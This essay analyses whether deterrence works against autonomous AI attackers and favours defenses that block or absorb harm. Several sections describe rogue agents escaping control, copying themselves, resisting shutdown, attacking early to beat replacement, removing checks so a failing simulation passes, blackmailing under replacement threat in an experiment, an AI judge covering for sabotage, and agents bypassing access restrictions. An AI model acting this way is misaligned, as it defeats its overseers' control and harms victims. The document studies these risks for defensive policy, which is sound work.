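# Deterrence and attacker-independent defenses against attacks by AI

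## How defenses that dissuade differ from defenses that block

Deterrence prevents an action by making whoever is considering it expect to end up worse off. States use it to prevent nuclear war, courts and police use it to limit crime, and governments have more recently tried to extend it to attacks on computer networks. It is one of two broad ways to protect people from an attacker. The other is to make the attack fail, or to limit the damage when it succeeds, with measures such as locks, filters, vaccines and spare generators. Most security arrangements combine the two. A bank vault, for example, both stops burglars and discourages them from trying. Against human attackers, there is seldom a reason to separate the two effects.

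The difference between defenses that dissuade and defenses that block matters for attacks by autonomous agents. An autonomous agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps without a human choosing each one. It acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that developed, deployed or uses it. If such an agent carries out an attack, there may be nobody controlling it who fears prison, a lawsuit or a counter-attack. Defenses that rely on fear could then become less effective, while a lock would work as well as before.

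Attribution (establishing which system carried out an attack and which principal is behind it), legal liability, identity verification and retaliation work largely through fear. Hardened software and redundant infrastructure work largely by blocking or absorbing harm, as do far-UVC and metagenomic surveillance, which defend against disease. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light near 222 nanometres that inactivates airborne germs in occupied rooms. Metagenomic surveillance is the sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, to find pathogens nobody was looking for. A defense is actor-agnostic if it reduces harm no matter who or what attacks, and whether or not the attacker knows about it.

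### What a threat needs in order to work

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force is used to seize, hold, disarm or shut out, and its success depends on the opponent's strength, not on what the opponent wants. Coercion uses the power to hurt, and it succeeds only by changing what the opponent chooses to do. Schelling wrote that force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, "but suffering requires a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose".

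One of Schelling's examples is close to the problem of deterring AI. A tank or a bulldozer can push through an intersection whatever other drivers want. An ordinary motorist can only threaten a collision, and has to hope that the other driver values his car, sees the danger and can steer. Schelling noted that this threat does not work against an unmanned vehicle. An AI agent is only partly like an unmanned vehicle, because it has no human driver but plans its own route around obstacles. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also avoids penalties.

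Schelling's account yields four conditions for deterrence. The attacker must perceive the threat, value what it puts at risk, and believe that the defender will carry it out. The attacker must also be able to choose otherwise and to escape the penalty by doing so. Schelling observed that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but gives him no choice. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, calls this last condition reassurance and argues that AI can weaken it. If a government delegates a military decision to an AI agent and cannot easily take it back, its adversary has less reason to believe that backing down will bring safety.

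Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes and wants, so it can fail even when the defender has every means of retaliation. In *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019) at Sandia National Laboratories define deterrence as an adversary holding back because it believes it would lose more than it gained by attacking. *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 study of cyberattack, notes that some attackers competently weigh what they could lose and gain, then attack anyway because of ideology, insanity or a belief in luck. The chapter also describes what US military planners call tailored deterrence, which starts by asking whom to deter, from which action, with which threat and against which target. It lists national leaders, leaders of smaller groups and private citizens as people to deter.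 An AI agent operating without human control is not on that list, and the hardest question it raises is whom to threaten.

### Punishment, denial, entanglement and norms

Theorists distinguish two ways of making an attack seem not worth carrying out. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to be harmed afterwards. Deterrence by denial prevents it by making the attacker expect it to fail. A lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) calls this perhaps the most significant distinction in the academic literature on nuclear deterrence, and refers readers to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder.

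Denial differs from defense, although the same equipment often serves both. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) set out to join deterrence and defense in one theory. Snyder wrote that deterrence works on the enemy's "intentions" and defense reduces the enemy's "capability" (quoted in Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). A missile shield deters by denial if the adversary knows of it and therefore does not fire, and it defends if the adversary fires and the interceptors hit.

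Drawing on a 1959 monograph by Snyder, Yamashita describes punishment as a threat of heavy damage that the attacker may doubt, because a defender who retaliates with hugely destructive weapons risks the same in return. Denial threatens smaller losses, but the attacker can count on them and estimate them more easily. For most of the Cold War, punishment got nearly all the attention. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) attributes this to strategists viewing the whole subject in terms of nuclear war, where the prospect of mutual destruction left denial a minor part.

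Computer networks renewed interest in deterrence by denial. The political scientist Joseph Nye recounts in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that early writers on cyber deterrence played down punishment because a victim often could not tell who had attacked. In 2010 the US deputy secretary of defense, William Lynn, said that deterrence would have to rest more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation. Nye lists four means of dissuasion: punishment, denial, norms, which make an attack damaging to the attacker's reputation, and entanglement, where attacker and victim depend on each other so closely that a successful attack hurts both. In his example of entanglement, the Chinese army urged the government in 2009 to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much the sale would cost China, and the government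 sided with the bank.

Punishment requires the victim to identify the attacker, and norms do to a degree, since the victim can't shame an attacker it can't name, but denial and entanglement work without identification. In Nye's summary, which Uribe and colleagues reproduce, denial works on small states and non-state groups but poorly on the most advanced intruders, while entanglement works on a major trading state such as China and much less on North Korea. An AI agent has no trade to lose and usually no reputation of its own to protect. It does depend on electricity and networks, so attacking either might cut off its own power or connection, though this restrains it only if it is trying to keep running.

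### The attacker's sum

A simple rule puts these ideas on one scale. An attacker who weighs gains against losses attacks if

pG − qS − c > 0

G is the gain from a successful attack, and p is the chance of success. S is how severe the sanction feels to the attacker, q is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, and c is the cost of trying. G, S and c can be in any unit, as long as all three use the same one.

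| Case | p | G | q | S | c | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker feels the sanction | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 150 | 5 | −15 | No attack |
| Attacker does not feel it | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 45 | Attack |
| Same attacker, hardened target | 0.04 | 100 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 | −1 | No attack |
| Same target, attempts almost free | 0.04 | 100 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 | 3.99 | Attack, which fails 96% of the time |

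With the first row's figures, (pG − c)/q is 45/0.4, so any sanction above 112.5 is enough to deter. If the chance of punishment drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the sanction has to exceed 450. If the sanction S is zero, a better chance of catching the attacker adds no deterrence, because the expected punishment, qS, is still zero.

Hardening the target can still dissuade an attacker who is unaffected by sanctions, but only if an attempt costs something. With S at zero, the attacker holds back if p is below c/G. That threshold is 5% when an attempt costs 5, and one in ten thousand when it costs 0.01. Nye describes denial as working partly by using up the attacker's time and resources, and he assumes both are limited. That assumption is weaker for software that can run all night for the price of electricity and rented processors.

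In the table's last row, the hardened target no longer dissuades anyone but still stops 96 of 100 attempts, though an agent that can try again is more likely to succeed than this figure suggests. A technical defense can thus dissuade an attacker who expects to fail and block one who tries, but only blocking works whether or not the attacker has a mind.

Dissuasion depends on the attacker's estimate of p, while blocking depends on its true value. A dummy camera changes only the estimate. If the defender makes a repair in secret, only the true value changes. Nye writes that Japan might have judged the costs and benefits of attacking more accurately if it had better understood the resilience of the United States after Pearl Harbor. Because Japan misread that resilience, it did not deter the attack, but it still allowed the United States to absorb the blow.

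Yamashita gives Alexander George's version of the formula used by deterrence theorists, in which deterrence is likely to succeed if p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the chance of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage it risks and B its benefit. With the figures above, 0.4 × 155 = 62 and 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the condition is narrowly met. Without the 150 of feared damage, the left side falls to 2 and the condition fails. George's formula counts the benefit only when no retaliation follows, which suits an invasion. But a data thief can succeed and still go to prison later, so the rule above has separate terms for the chance of success and the chance of punishment.

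### Doubts about denial

Snyder himself conceded a point made by critics of deterrence by denial, that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between punishing and denying. A defended border, for example, frustrates an invader and also kills his soldiers. *Legacies Worth Considering*, a US Army War College article, asks whether "denial" now covers approaches with little in common. The phrase "deterrence by denial" comes from thinking about nuclear coercion, while "denial of control" comes from naval strategy. Defense One's *Six reasons the Pentagon should retire ‘deterrence by denial’* (2023) calls the concept perhaps the most flawed and underexamined part of the conventional wisdom behind US defense policy.

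The National Academies object that deterrence by denial is hard in practice. A country has to convince attackers that its defenses work, and decades of experience suggest that it is very difficult to install good computer security across a whole society and use it well. Martin Libicki of the US Naval Academy looks for a way around this. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, published in *per Concordiam*, reports that he wants to keep an enemy from starting even a fight it may lose, and that one way is to show that a successful cyberattack would bring little military advantage. In the rule, the defender then lowers G and leaves p unchanged. For example, spare generators lower G for an attacker who wants to cause a blackout.

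Denial also has advocates. A paper from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that US strategy should rest more on denial than on punishment, and *Beyond deterrence* calls the long neglect of denial a missed opportunity. Most of the dispute is over whether denial changes an opponent's mind. That question doesn't matter when the attacker has no fear, because a defense can block an attack without discouraging the attacker. Only the National Academies' complaint still applies in full, because a defense that nobody has installed can neither deter an attack nor block it.

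### Punishment and incapacitation

Schelling observed that a prison meant to confine criminals succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds if it has to hold very few. Criminologists also make this distinction. Sever and Kleck's *Punishment and Crime* reviews deterrence and incapacitation as separate mechanisms by which legal punishment might reduce crime. Incapacitation stops an attacker by removing its means, such as its computers or accounts, rather than by changing its decision to attack.

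For AI, the distinction is easy to miss because one act can serve either purpose. A company that switches off the servers running a misbehaving agent incapacitates it. If the company announces this policy in advance and hopes that knowing about it will make agents behave better, it is also attempting deterrence. Only the deterrence depends on how the agent regards being switched off.

Incapacitation also requires less attribution than deterrence. Nye notes that locating a machine does not reveal who instigated the attack. A hosting company can shut down the machine without knowing the instigator, whereas a court has to identify them. A victim can act without identifying the machine or the instigator, by publishing the attacker's code so that everyone patches the flaw it exploits. Nye compares this to disarming the attacker by force.

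The National Academies saw virtually no prospect of reducing a cyberattacker's capabilities by striking first, because cyberweapons are so easy to acquire, preparations are mostly invisible, and attack programs may already be in other countries' systems. They were writing about states with human hackers. An AI agent needs computers to run on, which defenders can seize, but the same pessimism applies if the agent can copy itself to new machines.

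### What remains when the fear is gone

The distinction between dissuading and blocking gives a test for sorting defenses. Remove the attacker's fear, and ask what protection remains.

| Defense | What it does through fear | What remains without fear | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Makes an attacker expect punishment | Nothing by itself, but it can show defenders which machines or accounts to shut down | Mixed, mostly dissuades |
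| Legal liability | Threatens an attacker's assets | Nothing against the attacker | Dissuades |
| Identity verification | Leaves a trace that leads back to a person | Bars anyone who cannot pass the check | Mixed |
| Retaliation | Threatens loss after an attack | Nothing, unless the strike also destroys the attacker's means | Dissuades, with incapacitation as a possible by-product |
| Hardened software | Makes an attack look futile or expensive | Attempts still fail as often as the defense is good | Blocks |
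| Far-UVC | Makes releasing a germ look less rewarding | The light still inactivates germs in the air | Blocks |
| Metagenomic surveillance | Makes a secret release look likely to come to light early | Earlier warning, which protects only if people act on it | Actor-agnostic, but depends on a response |
| Redundant infrastructure | Makes an attack look pointless | Service continues, unless one fault disables several supposedly independent backups at once (a common-cause failure) | Absorbs |

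Identity verification is the clearest example of a defense that both blocks and dissuades. A cloud company that requires a passport before renting out processors turns away customers who have none, and it also keeps a record that investigators can use to trace the customers it accepts. The record won't deter an attacker who doesn't fear being caught, but that attacker still has to pass the check. The protection that remains depends on how hard the check is to fool.

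Attribution, or finding the source of an attack, can help dissuade or block attackers, but only if somebody acts on the finding. A prosecution meant to warn others has no value if they don't fear punishment, whereas cutting off a server works regardless.

The test removes the attacker's fear of consequences but not other people's, so liability may still lead an AI developer to test a product more carefully before release. The test also does not measure how good a defense is. A flimsy lock passes as easily as a good one, since both work without the burglar's cooperation.

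### Three ways to have nothing to lose

An attacker has "nothing to lose" if no available sanction lowers the value of attacking. The phrase predates the worry about AI. Nye quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, as saying that he feared catastrophic cyberattacks less from China than from "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose". The phrase covers at least three situations, which call for different responses.

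The attacker may have no assets. The National Academies point out that a country that makes little use of information technology offers few targets for a retaliatory cyberattack. Courts have a similar problem with defendants too poor to pay damages, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Here S is small because the defender can find nothing to take, and the remedy is to find someone connected to the attacker who has assets.

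Or the attacker may have no concern for itself. Nye writes that deterrence is always difficult with truly suicidal actors, such as terrorists seeking martyrdom. S is zero even if the defender carries out the sanction in full, because the attacker does not count it as a loss. Software might be built this way. But it might care about its task, and then a threat to the task could work where a threat to its survival would not.

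Finally, the attacker may expect the penalty whatever it does. Defense Priorities (2025), a US foreign-policy think tank, describes a state that expects to be shot regardless and so makes "a desperate grab for the gun". Suppose that an agent expects its operators to shut it down with probability 0.4 whether or not it attacks, and that it values staying in operation at 150. It stands to lose 60 either way, so the penalty cancels out and attacking is still worth 45. If a successful attack would also let it escape the shutdown, half of that 60 is added to the value of attacking, which rises to 75. Such an attacker may value its survival highly, but a harsher threat makes matters worse. A believable promise to spare it if it holds back could restore the deterrent.

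### Four kinds of attacker

"An attack by AI" can mean four different things, and what matters for deterrence is who could respond to a threat, and when.

In the most familiar case, a human uses AI as a tool, choosing the target, reading the results and stopping if the risk looks too great. Every condition for deterrence can hold, but AI can make an attack more worthwhile. If it raises the chance of success to 0.8, lowers the chance of punishment to 0.2 and cuts the cost to 1, the attacker whom a sanction of 150 deterred in the first row of the table now has an expected net gain of 49. The attacker still risks punishment, but that risk no longer outweighs the expected gain. Uribe and colleagues expected punishment to matter most for the most severe attacks, because few adversaries can mount them and the culprit is therefore easier to identify. That expectation is weaker if AI enables many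 people to mount severe attacks.

A human may instead launch an agent and leave it to run. A threat can still deter this person before the launch. Lonergan distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from starting, from compellence, which makes someone stop what they have already begun. After the launch, compelling the person achieves nothing unless they can still stop the agent, for example with an off switch.

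An agent may also exceed its instructions. Its principal might want something lawful, such as a finished software test, and the agent might break into another company's server to get it. No human weighed the gain from this attack against the penalty, so the threat of punishment for attackers would not have deterred the principal. Liability can still make principals set limits and supervise more carefully, and they can still switch the agent off.

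A rogue agent acts against its principals' wishes, and they can no longer stop it. If it also earns or steals the money and computing power it needs, defenders cannot end the attack by threatening a human, so a threat has to sway the agent itself. If that fails, defenders can still harden the targets, limit the damage, make each attempt take more resources or take away the computers the agent runs on.

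## The case that deterrence fails against autonomous agents

Once an agent has escaped its principals, only the agent itself is left to threaten, and several defense researchers and legal scholars doubt that such a threat would work, for two reasons. A rogue agent might put itself out of reach of punishment, which would bring q, the chance of punishment, close to zero. And even an agent that courts and companies can easily reach may not value the things that penalties take away from people, in which case S, the felt severity, would be close to zero. Either would make the expected punishment in the attacker's calculation negligible.

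### An attacker beyond the reach of sanctions

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make the argument about reach in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. They argue that the current US defense program, planned before capable AI existed, cannot preserve national security by itself. They still see a role for deterrence. They suggest that if a rival state used AI to find a way to disable American nuclear forces, the United States could maintain its deterrent by preparing more varied ways to retaliate.

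Generous and colleagues are more pessimistic about a powerful AI outside human control. They think it is unlikely to weigh costs and avoid punishment as deterrence requires. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. They make this point in one sentence, but the reasons are easy to reconstruct. Sanctions cut off trade, which an agent running on stolen processors does not need. A court can freeze only the accounts it can find. A missile can destroy a data center but not the copies running elsewhere.

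Existing doctrine has no answer to such an attacker, in their view, because defense planners prepare for states and for groups of people. They allow that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term, and name three needs:

- Monitoring, to complement what AI companies already do. It would include a computer cut off from all networks, on which researchers could study rogue AI in realistic settings.
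- Stronger operational security. Developers now train AI models on the same methods that defenders use to detect malicious behavior, and on public discussions of how to counter it, which the paper compares to handing an adversary the war plans.
- Dedicated teams and resources, ready in advance in case a malicious AI escapes human control.

None of these is a threat. The teams would incapacitate the AI, and the secrecy even works against deterrence by denial.

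The paper supports its claims about AI's capabilities better than its claims about AI's motives. It cites research in which AI models deceived their overseers, were more persuasive than people and showed some potential for copying themselves to rented computers. It cites no experiment to support its claim that a rogue AI would not respond to threats. It also describes the AI as "self-preserving", which implies that the AI has something to lose. The argument therefore depends more on the defender being unable to carry out a threat than on the AI being indifferent to it.

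### When a tool becomes a threat actor

Security analysts use the term "threat actor" for a person or group that carries out attacks. Malicious software normally doesn't qualify, because it follows fixed instructions on someone else's behalf. An agent would qualify if it could run a whole campaign alone. Like a criminal hacking group, it would have to set up the computers it runs on, coordinate its copies, obtain money and processing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and change its methods when defenders respond.

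The operators of an autonomous agent could lose control of it if its goals differ from theirs, an adversary hijacks it, or several agents interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Its attack would then continue with nobody in charge. States rarely do all the damage they could with cyberattacks, partly because they fear retaliation. But a rogue agent has no cities or economy to protect, and it might keep pursuing a military objective after the government that gave it the objective wants peace.

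No such agent exists yet, and it would be hard for an AI to become one. An early rogue agent might fail to pay for its own computing and stop running. It would also have to keep its goals stable while changing its methods, and resist its former operators' attempts to regain control. In 2017 a researcher halted much of the spread of WannaCry, a ransomware program, by registering a web address that worked as an off switch. A rogue agent would have to find and remove any such switch. Defenders could still try incapacitation, though they would have to work across many countries at once.

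### Penalties that take away nothing the agent values

The second argument applies to agents that are still under human control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the law on people who act for others, such as employees, trustees and company directors. That law relies heavily on self-interest, since disloyal agents risk dismissal, fines, prison and loss of reputation. Kolt writes that AI agents do not "by default" explicitly value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or imprisonment would deter them. Loss of reputation has the same weakness. Dismissal can still remove an AI agent, unless the agent can resist shutdown or people depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

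Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. A customer-service agent may give a false answer because a situation is unlike its training data. No penalty deters an error that the agent doesn't know it is making. An agent that damages a hospital's network because it misread the limits of its task would be equally hard to deter.

Kolt says "by default", which allows for exceptions, and he points to research in which AI systems showed a tendency to seek power. He also notes a similar difficulty with companies, which the law fines even though they cannot feel fear. But fines deter companies because their owners and managers lose money, so the comparison helps only when there are people behind the agent.

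*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), also from Los Alamos, describes the same gap from the point of view of someone who runs supercomputers. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that reveals the error. A human scientist knows that such a shortcut could later damage their career. The agent may predict just as accurately that the shortcut will hide a problem, but it does not have "a personal future to protect". When the laboratory finds out, engineers alter the model or its permissions, and the people responsible take the blame. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

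DeBardeleben claims that most deployed systems lack "durable self-regarding preferences", meaning lasting preferences about their own future. A single call to a language model often keeps no memory of earlier calls unless developers add one. He sees the same lack of preferences in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, an AI company, where the agent kept pursuing the objective it had been given after its containment failed. The lack of memory can be checked by looking at how developers build these systems, but inferring a lack of preferences from it is less certain, because a system without memory can still have the same tendencies each time it runs. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems could care about staying in operation. He and Kolt both warn that designing systems to care about this could backfire, since an agent with something to protect has a reason to resist shutdown.

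### Copies, short lives and early replacement

Punishment requires an offender who still exists when the penalty arrives. An instance, meaning one running copy of a model, may exist only for the minutes or hours its task takes, while an investigation can last months. The operator could still delete the model or penalize a later instance, but this would affect the earlier instance's decision to attack only if it expected the penalty and cared about it.

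Copying also weakens punishment by reducing what an agent loses when one copy is deleted. Suppose an agent would lose 150 if all its copies were deleted, and it runs 1,000 copies of equal value. It then loses only 0.15 when one is deleted. With a 0.4 chance of punishment, the expected penalty falls from 60 to 0.06. To restore the threat, defenders would have to find nearly all the copies. If they find each copy with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, they find all of 100 copies about 37% of the time, and all of 1,000 only about four times in 100,000. Real copies are not independent, though. They may run the same code and leave the same traces, so one good detection method might expose most of them. Copying also doesn't protect an agent against threats to the goal its copies share.

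A third difficulty is that a model may act early if it expects to be replaced. Developers regularly replace their models, and a model with goals of its own might expect its successor not to share them. Suppose that a takeover or escape is worth 100 to the model, that any attempt subtracts 1, whether or not it succeeds, and that the chance of success is 5% now and would be 40% next year. An attempt has an expected value of 4 now and 39 next year, so a patient model would wait, giving defenders another year. But if the model has a 95% chance of being replaced first, waiting is worth only 5% of 39, or 1.95, and it does better to act now. In this example, acting now is better when the chance of replacement exceeds about 90%. A threat of deletion adds little deterrence, because the model already expects to be replaced.

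The arithmetic assumes that a model has goals extending beyond its own replacement and plans for them. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies and threatened them with replacement. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked information. So the prospect of replacement can prompt harmful acts, at least in a simulation, but the experiment doesn't show that the models were comparing their chances now with their chances later.

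### How much depends on the AI's motives

One objection to deterring AI agents is that punishment works on humans through desire, fear and pain. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that an agent, by definition, behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. It can "want" something in that purely behavioral sense, so a penalty that gets in the way of the outcome might change what it does, even if it feels no fear.

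*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a similar idea. A superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare needs zinc, which it can buy or steal. Stealing is cheaper, so the AI buys only if it expects a punishment that makes theft worse than trade. If humans would lose more by imposing the punishment than by tolerating the theft, the threat is not credible and the AI steals. The model assumes that the AI cares about resources and calculates correctly, much as Generous and colleagues assume the opposite response.

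The economic model also predicts that an AI will steal if humans cannot impose the sanction, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to about a rogue agent that has copied itself widely. They disagree about agents that humans can still punish. For those agents, the outcome depends on whether the particular system treats a penalty as an obstacle, which only experiments can determine.

### Spending on what works without a threat

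Even without certainty that deterrence fails, uncertainty about AI motives is a reason to put more money into blocking attacks and absorbing harm, since blocking doesn't depend on the attacker fearing punishment.

In criminology, routine activity theory holds that a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. It takes the supply of offenders as given and looks for ways to protect targets and supervise places. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 11 families of criminological theory with 18 documented incidents involving AI agents. The three that fitted best included routine activity theory but not deterrence. They present the comparison as a first test of plausibility, and it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. The usual caveat to routine activity theory is that offenders who find one route blocked look for another.

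For agents still working inside an organization, DeBardeleben recommends narrow permissions, a separate reviewer for risky actions, records that nobody can alter, and a way to undo changes. The reviewer has to be truly independent, because one that shares the agent's dispositions can fail from the same cause (a common-cause failure). He cites simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which an AI judge declined to report a research agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the project.

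Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to society as a whole in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They expect controls on AI models to become less effective as training gets cheaper and more groups can build or modify dangerous systems, so they argue that society should also reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread. Of their three kinds of measures, avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defense limits the initial damage if the use occurs anyway, and remedy limits the consequences of that damage. The table lists their examples for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and what each would do against an agent that no penalty would deter.

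| Stage | Examples from Bernardi and colleagues | Against an agent with nothing to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International justice agreements, better detection of intrusions | Prosecution does not discourage the agent, but detection can still help people cut off its access |
| Defense | AI-assisted cyber defense, networks for sharing information | Works as well as the defense itself |
| Remedy | Compensation, redundant infrastructure, rapid repair | Works, though someone has to pay the compensation |

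Avoidance is the only stage that loses much of its effect against an AI that is indifferent to punishment, because one of its two methods is to threaten a penalty. The other method, keeping the AI away from the resources it needs for an attack, still works. Bernardi and colleagues match these methods to deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial, respectively.

Road safety shows how the methods combine. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones protect people regardless of who is driving, while speed limits and drink-driving laws work only if drivers fear the police or accept the norm.

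Preparation of this kind is expensive and tends to come late. Generous and colleagues note a deep reluctance to spend scarce money on protection against threats that may never materialize. They also admit they have found no satisfactory answer to small groups gaining access to powerful weapons through AI.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted what he calls defensive acceleration, the idea that society should speed up protective technologies in particular. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) tests the idea against a superhuman attacker. AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in 2030, waits until they have infected almost everyone, triggers them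 with a chemical spray, and then uses drones to kill most of the survivors.

Buterin objects that in the scenario, the leading AI grows enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though cancer and aging are cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

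He proposes several layers of defense against disease. Air filtering, ventilation and ultraviolet (UVC) light would remove or inactivate germs in shared air, cutting transmission roughly fourfold. Passive testing would tell people within hours that they were infected so they could isolate, cutting it by another factor of three. Strengthening the immune system in the airways might add a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, within his estimate of 10- to 20-fold. Passive testing would also screen the environment for unknown viral sequences, which would make a silent worldwide infection hard to hide.

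Buterin says the layers would stop even measles from spreading. One measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that number to one or below, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the outbreak would continue. Adoption matters even more. If each layer reached only a random half of transmissions, the three reduction factors would fall to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and the combined reduction would fall from 18-fold to about 2.9-fold. Buterin concedes that the layers don't cover tiny killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules).

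He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most specialists. An attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws at first, but developers with similar tools can find them before releasing the software. He also proposes sandboxing (isolating programs from one another), mathematical proof that code behaves as intended, and hardware that people can inspect. He expects bugs to survive mainly in less important software and where human intentions are hard to specify. His evidence includes a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but he took this trend from a survey generated by an AI research tool, so it is weak support for such a strong conclusion.

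An AI could also persuade people that they need no defenses. Buterin wants less centralized news and social media, and AI assistants that are loyal to their users and run on the users' own devices. He cites a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Getting everyone to use such tools quickly would be hard, but he thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and key programmers might be enough in a short crisis.

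These defenses work only if local authorities that the leading AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot hack every region's defenses at once, and it does not dominate public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. Critics reply that a superior AI would find a way around any fixed defense. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it for attack, whereas an air filter would be much less useful to it.

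Buterin calls his arguments speculative and does not expect the defenses to win outright. He argues that a high chance that an attack would fail, even partly, would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. This is deterrence by denial, so it assumes an AI that weighs its prospects and has a position worth keeping. A model that expects to be replaced next month may have no such position and attack anyway. The filters and tests could then only limit how many people it infects.

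## The case that there is still a human to deter

Even if punishment can't deter an AI agent, the people around it usually have something to lose. A company trained the model, somebody deployed it, somebody gave it a task, and somebody owns the computers it runs on. Those who want to deter people rather than machines argue that every AI attack so far has involved such people, and that governments should target them with lawsuits, prosecutions and sanctions.

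Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said in September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as having "wills and desires of their own", according to the Straits Times article *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that audit trails had shown agents carrying out the instructions they received.

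That last claim fits one incident poorly. In June 2026 an OpenAI model researching Australian medicine spending met access restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and found another way in. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". But whether or not the agent obeyed them, deterring people requires that somebody could have prevented the attack and would have done so if the penalty for failure had been large enough.

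### The people behind an agent

| Person or company | What they control | Why a threat may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safeguards and tests | The damage may exceed everything the company owns |
| Deployer | The agent's permissions and monitoring | It may be unable to see how the model works |
| User | The task, and whether to run the agent at all | The user may be poor or anonymous |
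| Compute provider | The machines and customer accounts | It may not know what its customers are running |
| Recruited helper | Physical acts, bank accounts, introductions | The helper may not know what the job is for |

In *d/acc* (2025), an earlier essay on defensive technology, Buterin compares holding users, deployers and developers liable for harm caused by AI. He thinks liability on users gives the best incentives, because the user decides how the AI is used. It would also favor AI that keeps responding to a person's wishes over AI that sustains itself. The usual objection is that a user without money cannot pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is not too small to sue, so developers would still want to sell products unlikely to get their customers sued. But he accepts that somebody with resources needs a reason to take care, and that deployers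 and developers are easy to find.

Some companies are trying to shift the cost of their AI's mistakes to their customers. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the biggest providers now has terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If courts enforce such terms, the customer pays but cannot change how the provider trains its model.

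A deeper objection is that perhaps nobody deserves the blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm by a machine whose behavior its maker could not foresee. The agent has no guilty mind in law, the developer did not predict the crime, and the user did not ask for it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects this reasoning in a lawsuit against OpenAI over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), his complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A developer can foresee that an agent might break into a server without knowing which one.

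### How liability works before any harm

A court awards compensation after the harm, but a company that expects to pay can reduce what it owes by taking care beforehand. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of damage in a year. If its developer must pay for all of it, the expected loss is $10 million. Monitoring that costs $3 million and cuts the risk to 2% is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by $6 million. The developer would not buy a second $3 million safeguard that cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, because it reduces the expected loss by only $2 million.

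The incentive weakens if victims often fail to collect compensation. They may not know whose agent attacked them, or may have no evidence about the developer's safeguards. If they win compensation in one case out of four, the monitoring saves the developer only $1.5 million, which is less than it costs.

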